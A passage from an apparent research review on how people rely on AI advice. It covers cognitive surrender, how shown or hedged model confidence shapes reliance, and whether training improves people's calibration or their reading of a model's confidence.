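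Payment helped a little. In Studies 2 and 3, people who stood to lose money consulted the AI less often, and in all three experiments those with AI access got more right. They still answered far too often. With these payments, answering is worthwhile only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. Based on the published averages for Study 2, someone without AI would have lost about 8 cents over the six questions, and someone with it about 38 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know" responses, but they did not find this in any of the three experiments.

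The fact that the advice was wrong doesn't support the claim that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because participants didn't know the questions had been chosen to make the model fail. Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that all three failed on the hardest but were often right on the others. Someone used to chatbots of that standard had decent grounds for 76% confidence. Nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the advice is usually right, and in that case the drop might be an improvement.

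Still, people could not tell when the advice was wrong. Some also gave up correct answers to follow it, since the groups with AI access answered more questions but got fewer right.

This differs greatly from the usual finding that people move only about a third of the way towards an adviser. The order of events probably explains much of the difference. Participants in judge-adviser experiments form their own view first, whereas these people could go straight to the AI, so they often had no view of their own to defend.

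### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) define "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* as adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a particular task, such as a sum, but keeps thinking about the problem.

Shaw and Nave's three experiments used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random.

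In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71% right when it was accurate and 32% when it was faulty. People with access opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time.

Access to the chatbot raised overall confidence from 65% to 77%. If the chatbot was right half the time, accuracy also rose, from 46% to about 51%, so overconfidence grew by about 6 points, less than the 12-point rise in confidence.

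The third experiment recorded people's confidence on each puzzle. Their average overconfidence hardly changed, at roughly 25 points without the chatbot and 26 with it. But they were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong, although their accuracy was 74% when it was right and 38% when it was wrong. Their confidence was still of some use in predicting accuracy, because among puzzles with the same quality of advice, a 10-point rise in confidence went with 22% higher odds of being right.

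Shaw and Nave also paid some of these participants for each right answer and told them after each puzzle whether they were correct. This raised the rejection rate for wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Accuracy rose from 31% to 46% on puzzles with wrong advice and from 69% to 81% on puzzles with right advice. Because the same participants received both payment and feedback, the experiment can't separate their effects.

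"Surrender" is a strong word for what the experiments measured, because they recorded people's answers. Someone who thinks about a puzzle, gets nowhere and trusts a chatbot that is usually right will give the same answer as someone who never thought about it. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at resisting wrong advice, which suggests that the ability to check an answer matters as well as the willingness to check it.

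Help from AI can also leave people underconfident. In *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, Cheatle and Banks (2026) had people make diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support. Confidence matched accuracy best among those who worked unaided. Handing over the judgement led to overconfidence, while handing over both judgement and memory led to underconfidence. As the title suggests, help can make people more accurate without making them correspondingly more confident.

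### When agreement becomes an echo

A person's agreement with a model is weaker evidence than it looks if her answer or confidence comes partly from the model. Suppose Hana checks invoices for fraud and is right 65% of the time on her own. A model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The table shows what happens if Hana sees the model's answer first and sometimes adopts it when she would otherwise have disagreed.

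| Share of would-be disagreements in which Hana adopts the model's answer | How often they agree | How often the shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 88% |
| Half | 80% | 83% |
| All | 100% | 80% |

The more Hana copies the model, the more often they agree and the less evidence their agreement adds. In the last row it adds none, because the shared answer is right exactly as often as the model is. Now suppose her confidence has also drifted to 80%. A manager who combines the two 80% confidences by adding log-odds will conclude that the answer is 94% likely to be right, when the true figure is between 80% and 88%, depending on how much she copied.

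In Li and colleagues' data, a participant's agreement with the model added little evidence that the model was right, even before any copying. In the group that used the model as an adviser, participants' first answers matched the model's at least 69% of the time. Participants were 64% accurate and the model was 80% accurate, so independent errors would have produced only 58% agreement. Correlated errors must account for the rest. On these figures, a shared first answer was right about 82% of the time, barely more than the model's 80%. After seeing the advice, participants agreed with the model 88% of the time, and their average confidence in those answers was typically within about 3 points of the model's. This was quite reasonable for the participants, but it would be a mistake for somebody else to count their confidence as a second opinion.

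Rising confidence also makes disagreements harder to settle correctly. On the same figures, the model was right in about three-quarters of the cases where a participant's first answer differed from the model's. A rule that follows whoever is more confident works well only if the participant is less confident than the model in most of those cases. If the participant's confidence has risen to the model's level, the rule will pick the participant about half the time.

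Asking people to answer before they see the model's output keeps their answers independent of the model's, but it protects their confidence less well. Participants in Li and colleagues' study always answered first, and their confidence still appears to have drifted.

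## Which ways of showing and sharing confidence help people decide?

Changing how an interface shows a model's confidence can make people rely on the model more or less without making them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose people accept 90% of a model's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. If a new display changes these figures to 88% and 40%, people have become better at spotting bad advice. If it changes them to 70% and 50%, they have only become more cautious, which helps when the model is usually wrong and hurts when it is usually right.

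### No display

People attribute confidence to a model even when it shows none. In the first of seven experiments in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), 113 people watched another person and a robot choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The same rules generated both agents' choices and response times. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. They also attributed more confidence to faster choices.

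The gap was similar when the researchers described the machine as a computer algorithm and showed no robot (57 against 48). It was smaller for quiz questions about countries' populations (63 against 59), and there was no overall gap when participants named the emotion on a face. In another experiment, participants answered first and then saw advice. When the advice contradicted their answer, their odds of switching were about four times as high if the advice came from an algorithm instead of a person.

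Colombatto and Fleming attribute the gap to beliefs about accuracy. They showed people two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and then asked them to rate each algorithm's confidence in new choices, on which both were right 65% of the time. Participants rated the previously better algorithm's confidence at 59 and the other's at 55. Beliefs about accuracy therefore affect the ratings, but a 25-point difference in accuracy changed them by only 4 points. Either people already believed strongly that the machine was better, or something else contributed to the larger gaps in the earlier experiments.

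Leaving confidence out works only if people can guess it accurately. In the image task, participants attributed more confidence to right choices than to wrong ones, but they could look at the images themselves. On the quiz questions, whether the answer was right had no significant overall effect on how much confidence they attributed to it. Speed is also a doubtful clue, because a long answer or busy servers can slow a chatbot down.

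### A number

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether showing people a model's confidence helps them decide. They asked 72 people to predict incomes from census profiles, with help from a model that was right about 84% of the time. Half the participants also saw how many times out of 10 the model was right on similar people, and these figures were well calibrated.

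Participants relied on the model more when its confidence was higher, even when they had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing its answer. But their decisions were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants may have had too little knowledge that the model lacked, so using their own judgement when its confidence was low would have helped little. With only nine people in each of its eight conditions, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

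Zhang and colleagues used frequencies because earlier research suggested that people understand them better than probabilities. They did not compare "8 times out of 10" with "80%", so we can't tell from their results whether using frequencies helped.

A model's confidence number is useful only if it is calibrated for the task at hand and the person has a fair idea of her own accuracy. Someone who is right 6 times out of 10 has good reason to defer to a model when its calibrated confidence is 8 out of 10, but she won't defer if she thinks she is right 9 times out of 10.

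A similarity score can look like a confidence level without being one. In an experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), software scored how similar two photos were and judged that they showed the same man if the score was above 60%. A score of 62% was therefore one of the software's closest calls, and 25% was a much clearer mismatch. Kokje and colleagues explained the cut-off to participants, but accuracy was no better when the scores appeared automatically than when people had to ask for them. They also cite two earlier studies in which similarity scores made no difference to overall performance.

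### Words

Chatbots convey confidence mainly through how they write. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's confidence reaches the reader this way. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Steyvers and colleagues compared these estimates with the model's token probabilities, which participants couldn't see.

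The token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. People's estimates had an AUC of only about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the overestimation would probably be smaller on a more typical set of questions.

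Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with replies that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

Explanations helped people more when the wording matched the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, and then analysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the models' token probabilities. In these cases, people's estimates of whether an answer was right were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the models' usual explanations. The analysis only simulated consistently matched wording, since every participant had seen mismatched wording too. People who saw only matched wording might learn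 to rely on it more.

Even so, people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to choose a better one.

An AI's expression of doubt is more useful to people who can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

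| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 75% | 73% |
| AI with general hedges | 78% | 68% |

Only the first-person hedges made a significant difference compared with the AI that never hedged. But Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. People in the first-person group did almost as well on answers without a hedge (74%) as on those with one (76%), which suggests that the hedges made them more careful in general. They also reported searching the web more often when an answer was hedged (34% versus 23%).

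Caution helped because the AI was so inaccurate that people did better without it. In the first-person group, people were about 8 percentage points more accurate on hedged answers than on unhedged ones when the AI was wrong, and 3 points less accurate when it was right. By those estimates, hedging at random would stop helping once the AI was right about three-quarters of the time.

The exact phrase matters too. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's". Reliance also differed between two similar phrases, at 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so some of that difference may be chance. Still, a developer can't assume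 readers will treat similar phrases alike.

### Hedging the right answers and the wrong ones

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested whether it matters which answers a model hedges. The 210 participants read recorded conversations in which a person described a puzzle piece and GPT-4.1 tried to pick it from 24 similar ones. The model picked correctly only about 36% of the time. Participants decided whether to accept each move, usually without seeing the board.

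| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, plus hedges when the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A plain description helped a lot, because people could compare the description with what the speaker had asked for. When the wrong moves were also hedged, people did nearly as well as those who could see the board, but the researchers needed the answer key to know which moves to hedge.

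Hedging moves based on the model's own uncertainty made people reject many correct moves. Of the 42 moves this method flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong. About 64% of all the moves were wrong, so the hedges were hardly better placed than random ones. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. That is plausible, although the differences between this group and the group that saw only descriptions were not statistically significant.

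How well verbal hedges work therefore depends on the model's sensitivity and calibration, and on the reader taking each phrase to mean what the developer intended. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers not present confident wording as a calibrated probability unless they have validated it for the specific task and setting.

### Colours and highlighted passages

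Colour can show confidence in several possible answers at once. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) had 135 people sort blurred images into 16 categories. After a first attempt, participants saw advice from one of three image classifiers. Some saw only its top answer, while others saw the categories shaded green, darker for higher confidence.

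| Classifier | Effect of shading on odds of a correct final answer | Effect of shading on odds of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than people | −23% | +56% |
| About as good as people | Not significant | +41% |
| Better than people | +14% | −30% |

For someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, these odds mean being right about 64% of the time with the worst classifier and 73% with the best. With the best classifier, people switched less but were right more often, so the shading seems to have helped them choose when to switch. With the worst classifier, the shading encouraged them to follow bad advice.

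The worst classifier was also the worst calibrated, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that its misleading confidence may have caused the harm. They acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of poor calibration from those of poor accuracy. The shading also revealed the classifier's second and third choices, which may have affected people regardless of how confident it was.

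In longer text, an interface can mark the doubtful parts. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people answers to eight medical questions, with half of the answers wrong. One group was shown no uncertainty information, and the others were shown it for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word.

Word-level highlighting made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays didn't, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw the uncertainty of each reasoning step also checked outside sources less, perhaps because they felt the steps had already been checked. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, so the extra detail didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

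This may be partly because the word-level display used token probabilities. A word can have a low probability because several synonyms would fit, even when the claim is certainly true. The model can also make a false claim in words to which it assigns high probability. Highlighting works only if the marked words are the ones most likely to be wrong and readers don't assume that everything unmarked has been verified. Villavicencio and colleagues used different graphics and different ways of estimating uncertainty for each level of detail, so detail may not explain all the differences between groups.

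### Advice before or after the person's answer

An interface can also control when people see the advice. If they see it before thinking about the problem, it may anchor their judgement. Kokje and colleagues tested two ways to avoid this in their face-matching task, using software that was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

In one experiment, 80 people either saw the software's verdict with every pair of photos or had to ask for it. When they had to ask, they did so for only 27% of pairs, and overall accuracy was about the same either way. They tended to follow the advice they asked for, whether it was right or wrong. Advice on request works only if people know when they need help, and someone who is confidently wrong won't ask.

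In the other experiment, 86 people worked without advice, with immediate advice, or with advice that appeared only if their first answer contradicted the software. The published percentages imply these results for the last arrangement:

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer already matched the software's | 89% | 26% |
| Switched to the software's answer after a disagreement | 59% | 16% |

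People were therefore quite good at deciding when to defer to the software, even though it did not report its confidence. Their accuracy rose from about 88% on first answers to 93.2%. Always deferring would have given them the software's own accuracy, 92.5%. When people received the advice immediately, they reached about 92.3%, which was not statistically significantly different from the 93.2% they reached when they answered first.

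When the software was wrong, people ended up with its answer more often if they had answered first than if they saw its advice immediately (38% against 28%). This difference seems more likely to come from people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one after a disagreement than from the cases Kokje and colleagues blame, where a person's own mistake matched the software's and no disagreement appeared. People in those cases had made the mistake unaided, and immediate advice would only have confirmed it. The software was wrong on only about nine pairs in this experiment, so these results are uncertain.

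Showing advice only after a person and the software disagree means accepting any answer they agree on. This is reasonable when both are accurate and rarely make the same mistakes. The method also requires people to be unsure enough of a wrong first answer to reconsider it. In this experiment, they kept about 41% of the wrong answers that the software had correctly contradicted.

### Sharing confidence in both directions

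A person can also give her own confidence before seeing the model's. Participants did this in the alignment experiment by Li and colleagues, and those who received advice then gave their confidence in the joint decision. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also asked participants to rate their confidence as low, medium or high before showing them advice. As is usual, more confident participants switched answers less often.

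Asking people to rate their own confidence does not seem to be enough to help them judge when to follow an AI. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared how people relied on an AI before and after the researchers added features to the interface. Showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence produced no significant change. The paper suggests that users may struggle to relate their own confidence to the AI's accuracy.

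An interface could make this comparison for them, but just showing the two figures side by side could lead to worse decisions. Tom, the overconfident fraud checker, would see his 80% next to a calibrated model's 75% and keep his answer, although the model is usually right when they disagree. Side-by-side figures help only if both parties are calibrated, or at least miscalibrated to a similar degree. The person's confidence must also be independent of the model's, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that repeated exposure to a model's confidence can change a person's own.

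A safer display would use multicalibration, which works from the pair's record and doesn't need either party's stated confidence to be calibrated. It could show Tom that in past disagreements at these confidence levels, the model was right about two times in three. None of these experiments tested such a display.

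## Can people be trained to correct their own confidence and their reading of a model's?

Better displays rarely helped people tell good advice from bad. Another option is to train people, either to judge their own answers more accurately or to learn how far to trust a particular model's confidence. Feedback on past answers can improve people's calibration, and people quickly learn to adjust for a model that always overstates or understates its confidence. It is much less clear that either kind of training improves joint decisions, partly because practising on solved cases also makes people better at the task, which could itself explain any improvement.

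### Training without AI

In the classic experiment, *Training for Calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), participants gave probabilities for their answers in 11 sessions of 200 questions, with detailed feedback after each. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had much the same result. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

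Such a quick gain makes sense if people were mainly recalibrating their numbers, which takes only one good summary of their record.

Short training also helped volunteers predict geopolitical events in a large four-year forecasting tournament. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues report that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with untrained forecasters. The training covered general reasoning skills as well as probability, so better calibration may explain only part of the gain.

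Other attempts have failed. *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes a study by Martin and colleagues that compared feedback on whether answers were right with feedback based on a scoring rule. Neither reduced overconfidence.

Researchers also disagree about whether training can improve metacognitive sensitivity, which simply adjusting confidence ratings can't do. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019) had 61 people judge which of two images was brighter and rate their confidence from 1 to 4. Over eight training sessions, one group earned points for confidence that matched accuracy, and the other for correct brightness judgments. A program adjusted the brightness to keep everyone at about 75% correct, so the first group could not improve its confidence scores just by getting more answers right.

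The first group's confidence score (one minus the Brier score) rose, while the other group's fell. The first group's metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity adjusted for task performance, also rose. The improvement in confidence scores carried over to a memory test that neither group had trained on, but the evidence on whether the gain in efficiency carried over was inconclusive.

However, the first group's average confidence jumped in the first training session, and the scoring rule gave them a reason to raise it. The rule treated the four ratings as a 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% chance of being right, although their labels ran from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". A participant who was guessing had a 50% chance of being right and would naturally choose "very low", which scored 0.50 on average, while either of the middle ratings scored 0.72. Someone who was right 75% of the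 time could raise their average score from 0.64 to 0.81 by always saying "high" instead of "low".

Rouy and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, identified this mismatch as one of two flaws in the experiment. The other was that the initial session did not reward good confidence ratings. When they ran a similar experiment without these flaws, they found moderate evidence that training did not improve sensitivity. Carpenter and colleagues had simulated a general rise in confidence and found that it would lower efficiency, so a simple shift in ratings does not explain their result. But the later experiment tested the training itself under better conditions, so there is little reason to expect a gain in sensitivity.

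### Second thoughts, bets and feedback

In the second of their three studies, Ma and colleagues compared three ways to calibrate people's self-confidence. They asked 241 people to predict incomes from profiles, as in their first study, but without any help from AI. After ten profiles to get used to the task, each participant judged 20 more in one of four groups:

- One group had to think of the opposite. Before giving their confidence, they named details in the profile that favoured the other answer and the likeliest reason they might be wrong.
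- Another group could bet up to ten coins on each prediction, from an account of 200 coins worth $1.
- A third group first judged 20 extra profiles and learned the right answer after each one. They then saw a summary that compared their confidence with their accuracy.
- The control group received no calibration help.

| Method | ECE compared with control | Accuracy compared with control | Main drawback |
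|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of the opposite | Lower | Higher | More demanding and complex |
| Betting | No significant difference | Higher | Needs something to bet |
| Feedback | Lower | Higher | Needs extra time and cases with known answers |

Ma and colleagues suggest that betting failed to improve calibration because people didn't care enough about losing coins, but the rules of the bet may be a bigger problem. People won as many coins as they bet when they were right and lost that many when they were wrong, so someone with a 60% chance of being right would gain two coins on average from a ten-coin bet and one coin from a five-coin bet. The best strategy was therefore to bet ten coins on every answer that was more likely right than wrong, whether the chance was 55% or 95%. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score would have rewarded people for telling those chances apart.

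ECE may have been lower in the other two groups because people became more accurate, rather than less confident. Someone who is 78% confident and 65% accurate is overconfident by 13 points. If their accuracy rises to 72% and their confidence stays the same, their overconfidence drops to 6 points. Accuracy rose in all the groups that received help, and none of them had significantly fewer overconfident answers than the control group.

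The feedback after each answer was also flawed. It told participants whether they had been "over-confident" (sure but wrong), "under-confident" (unsure but right) or well matched. This is the matching rule from the first study, which counts ordinary luck as miscalibration, so even a perfectly calibrated person would often be labelled over- or under-confident. The summary was more useful because it compared confidence and accuracy over many answers.

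People could not tell on their own that they needed help. Those in the control group were the worst calibrated, but they rated their self-confidence as more appropriate than people who had thought of the opposite or received feedback rated theirs.

### Trained people with a model's advice

In their third study, Ma and colleagues tested whether the feedback method also improves joint decisions. Of 117 people, 57 went through the feedback session and 60 only tried a few demonstration tasks. Everyone then judged 20 profiles, once before and once after seeing advice from a model that was right on 75% of the profiles.

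The trained group had a lower expected calibration error, less under-reliance and higher final accuracy. Over-reliance did not fall significantly, and neither group was clearly better at settling disagreements with the model.

Most of the benefit probably came before the model gave any advice. The trained group's first answers were right 78% of the time, more often than either the model's or the untrained group's. Seeing the advice did not significantly improve the trained group's accuracy. The under-reliance measure also favours people who start with more right answers, regardless of how they treat advice.

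Practice could explain much of this. The trained group had seen 20 extra profiles with the right answers, which would have taught them something about who earns more than $50,000. A fairer control group would see the same solved profiles without feedback on confidence. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, an experiment on how people set reminders, separates the effects of accuracy feedback and confidence feedback in this way. One group only predicts its performance, another also learns how accurate it was, and a third also learns whether it was overconfident or underconfident.

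After the training, people who disagreed with the model more often chose the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the model's, though they did not switch to the model's answer more often overall. This reduced errors when the model was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and increased errors when its confidence was misleading. Although the model was well calibrated, its confidence was misleading on 7 of the 20 profiles, which may be one reason over-reliance did not fall.

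Ma and colleagues recommend checking a model's calibration before training its users. This is sensible because people who learn to follow the more confident party will follow an overconfident model too often, and because correcting only one party's confidence can lead people to choose the less accurate party's answer.

### Does a tutorial harm people who underestimate themselves?

Training might also need to differ from person to person. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gave 249 people two sets of six multiple-choice logic questions. Participants answered each question, saw advice from an AI that was right on four of the six, and answered again. After each set, they guessed how many of their final answers were right.

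Between the two sets, half of the participants completed a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. The others answered the same four questions without feedback.

In the first set, people who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those who judged their scores correctly and 50% for those who underestimated them. He et al. conclude that overestimating themselves leads people to rely too little on the AI.

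Rejecting good advice could also have caused people to be classed as overestimating themselves, because the scores included answers they had changed after seeing the advice. Suppose two people each guess that they got four right. One accepts a correct piece of advice and does get four. The other rejects it, gets three, and is classed as overestimating herself, though both made the same guess.

The tutorial's results look more worrying because people who had underestimated themselves got much worse, although those who had overestimated themselves seemed to improve.

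| First-set self-estimate | People given the tutorial | Accuracy: before → after | Accuracy in disagreements with the AI: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 37 | 73% → 55% | 68% → 44% |
| Too high | 50 | 46% → 51% | 27% → 41% |

The drop in the first row was statistically significant, but the improvements in the second row did not meet the strict standard the researchers had set for testing several hypotheses. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the people in the first row feel superior to the AI, or put them off using it by revealing its mistakes.

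Regression to the mean explains much of the contrast more simply. People who score unusually well are likely to have guessed too low, and those who score unusually badly are likely to have guessed too high. Sorting people by the gap between guess and score therefore puts many lucky people in the first row and many unlucky ones in the second. Luck matters a great deal with only six questions. If everyone had a 57% chance of getting each question right, close to the average in this experiment, about 19% of people would get five or six right and 22% would get two or fewer.

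Even without a tutorial, the lucky group should do worse on a second set of questions and the unlucky group better. In the experiment, both groups moved towards the overall average of 57%. He and colleagues found no significant overall difference on the second set between people who had the tutorial and those who did not. They suggest that the tutorial helped one group and harmed the other, and that these effects cancelled out, but the same result would appear if the tutorial did nothing.

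Regression to the mean may not explain everything. People who underestimated themselves ended up slightly below the overall average, when one might expect them to stay above it. But with only 37 people, that could easily be chance. A better test would compare them with people who also underestimated themselves but received no tutorial. The experiment included such people, but He and colleagues did not report this comparison.

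The evidence that the tutorial improved people's self-estimates has the same weakness. The average error in their guesses fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but the analysis left out everyone whose first guess was exactly right. Everyone remaining started with an error of at least one question, so the average would probably have fallen somewhat by chance even without the tutorial.

### Calibration borrowed from the model

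Cau and Spano tested whether feedback improves people's later calibration when they work without AI. In their main study, 159 people judged 20 income profiles with feedback after each answer. They then saw a summary of their confidence and accuracy, with a label of over-confident, under-confident or well calibrated. After that, they judged 20 new profiles without feedback. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's advice after answering, and for the third group a program chose when and how to show the advice, based on each person's earlier results. The AI was right on 75% of the profiles and well calibrated.

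| Group | Accuracy: with feedback → on new profiles | Overconfident people out of 53: with feedback → on new profiles |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% → 60% | 42 → 44 |
| Advice after the first answer | 63% → 70% | 49 → 25 |
| Tailored advice | 61% → 67% | 49 → 34 |

People who worked alone were no more accurate after the feedback session than during it, and more than four-fifths of them were still overconfident. This does not rule out an effect of the feedback, because every group received it and some people may have improved during the session.

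The label was also unreliable. Cau and Spano called people well calibrated if their average confidence was within 5 points of their accuracy. On 20 profiles, a perfectly calibrated person who averaged 60% confidence would fall outside that range by chance about half the time, and would then be told to correct an error she did not have.

The groups with AI advice did improve, but probably by copying the AI. Among people who had been overconfident in the feedback session and then saw advice after answering, final answers matched the AI's 88% of the time. When the AI was wrong, their final answers were wrong 86% of the time. Copying the AI every time would have raised their accuracy from 70% to 75%.

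Their confidence seems to have come from the AI too. In the group that saw advice after answering, average ECE fell from 0.16 on first answers to 0.09 on final answers to the same profiles. The training had not made their unaided judgement that reliable, and a poorly calibrated AI could have made their calibration worse.

### Learning to read a miscalibrated model

People may find it easier to learn about a model's confidence than to correct their own. *Learning to Trust* tested this with 200 participants and a simulated AI. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for one second and saw which colour the AI thought was most common, along with its confidence. They then judged whether the AI was right, and found out immediately. The colours were equally common, so the dots gave no clue and participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

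The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each.

| AI's confidence | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
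| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI started barely above chance but ended up doing as well as those with the standard AI. They had learned to correct for the overconfidence without anyone telling them about it.

The paper explains this with a learning model that uses log-odds. If the AI states confidence c, a person takes the probability that it is right to be v, where

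L(v) = b + w × L(c)

As before, L(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). Here b is the person's basic trust in the AI, and w is how strongly she responds to changes in its confidence. If b = 0 and w = 1, she takes the AI's confidence at face value. A lower b makes her more sceptical at every level of confidence, and a negative w means she trusts the AI less when its confidence is higher.

After each trial, she compares her expectation with what happened. If g is 1 when the AI was right and 0 when it was wrong, she updates both numbers:

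new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × L(c)

The learning rates α and β control how much one trial changes a person's beliefs. They can differ from person to person, and between trials when the AI is right and trials when it is wrong.

Suppose someone starts with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, the averages in the experiment. When the AI states 90% confidence, she expects it to be right 89% of the time, but its answer is wrong. With the learning rates typical of people facing the overconfident AI (0.46 for b and 0.05 for w after a mistake), b falls to 0.19 and w to 0.59. The next time the AI states 90% confidence, she will expect it to be right 82% of the time.

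If the AI makes a mistake when its confidence c is below 50%, L(c) is negative, so the same rule lowers b but raises w. She trusts the AI a little less in general, but has learned to take its low confidence more seriously.

By the last trial, the average b in the overconfident group had dropped to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8. Someone with those values reads a stated 50% as a 13% chance of being right, 60% as 32%, and 90% as 99%. They start to trust the AI when it states about 66% confidence, but the best cut-off was about 75%. People had therefore learned most, but not all, of the correction.

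The reversed scale was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants failed, meaning they were right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials. Fewer than 15% failed in each of the other groups. The average w of those who failed on the reversed scale ended near zero, so they had stopped using the AI's confidence rather than continuing to trust it when it was high. Successful learners reached an average of −2.15.

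In *Learning to Trust*, successful learners also updated w much faster than the others, about 30 times as fast after the AI's mistakes. This describes the difference between the groups more than it explains it, because the researchers sorted people by how well they had learned and then estimated their learning rates from the same answers.

A fully reversed confidence scale is unlikely in practice, but a model's confidence can be misleading in one kind of case and reliable in the rest, as with the model that mistook biopsy clips for tumours. Users may find this pattern harder to learn, because they have to notice which cases are different before they can correct for them.

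The experiment also made learning unusually easy. The AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5's token probabilities had an AUC of only 0.75. If an AI with that AUC were right half the time and its confidence followed similar bell curves, even someone who had learned the pattern perfectly could judge its answers correctly only about 68% of the time. Learning the pattern would also take longer, because the AI's confidence would be misleading on many trials.

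### Feedback at work

Participants in *Learning to Trust* found out after every trial whether the AI was right. At work, people may wait months to find out, or never do. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and a user starts out thinking 75% and 90% equally likely to be the true figure. She would need to see the outcomes of about 30 such answers, on average, before she could be 95% sure that the lower figure was correct. If she learns the outcome of only one in ten, the model would have to give about 300 such answers before she could be that sure.

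The outcomes people do learn can also be a biased sample. A radiologist is more likely to learn the truth about a scan if someone found it suspicious enough to order a biopsy, so she may see many of the model's false alarms but few of the tumours it missed. A lender who follows a model's advice to reject applicants never finds out which of them would have repaid. More experience won't correct a user's view of the model if she never learns the outcomes that would change her mind.

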